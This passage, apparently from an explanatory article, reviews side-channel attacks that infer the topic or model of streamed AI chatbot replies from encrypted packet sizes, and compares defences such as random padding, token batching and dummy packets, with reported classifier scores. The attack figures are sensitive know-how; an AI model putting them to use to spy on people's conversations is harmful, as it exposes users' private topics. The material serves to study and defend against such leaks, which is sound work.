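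This method is a poor fit for checkpoints, and sending at a constant rate would be simpler. At INTELLECT-2's transfer rate, a connection carries 369 MB in five seconds, so hiding whether a transfer is under way requires setting Δ to 369 MB. Even for a single measurement at ε = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of almost 2 GB, or 26 times what the connection can carry in a second.

### What AI providers changed

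Streamed replies need to reach the user quickly, so providers have mostly chosen defences that add less delay. McDonald and Bar Or told providers about their attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each streamed message, as the network company Cloudflare had done after an earlier attack. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied.

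McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which proved unusually hard to protect. They measured random padding on Microsoft's service and simulated the other two with recorded traffic from OpenAI. The scores combine precision and recall, as they did for the original attack.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Five tokens per message | 98.2% | 94.8% |
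| Injected dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

They think random padding is probably sufficient against current attacks, but its benefit is uncertain. In their main experiment, the same type of classifier scored only 91.3% on unpadded replies from the same Microsoft service. The unpadded scores in the main experiment and the padding test differ by more than the measured effect of the padding.

In the simulation, batching five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most other models. In practice, however, the attack still scored 99% on Alibaba's models, even though Alibaba already sent about 4.4 tokens per message. Injecting packets doubled or tripled the traffic. When a classifier used only packet sizes, this lowered the classifier's score from 90% to 72% for xAI's Grok 3 mini but did not lower it for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

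Padding can also be lost before a reply reaches the user. In the NETECHO study, Zhang and colleagues compared seven ways of delivering a model's replies and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large providers run themselves. Other companies' applications receive the reply from the provider, remove any padding and often send the text on to the user one token at a time. A classifier trained to choose among ten medical topics was right 73% of the time on traffic from OpenAI's developer API, which groups tokens, but 92% of the time on traffic from a chatbot built on that API. The company that runs the application therefore has to add its own padding on the connection to the user.

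Making every packet the same size would not hide the size of a burst, because a longer burst would still contain more packets. Pouryousef and colleagues estimate that burst sizes reveal 3.02 of the 3.32 bits needed to tell ten models apart. The total size of the reply reveals much less, and a classifier that used only total size identified the right model 23% of the time. An application that doesn't need to show text as it is generated can therefore wait and send the whole reply at once, padded to one of a few sizes. The user waits longer for the first word, and an observer can still measure how long the reply took.
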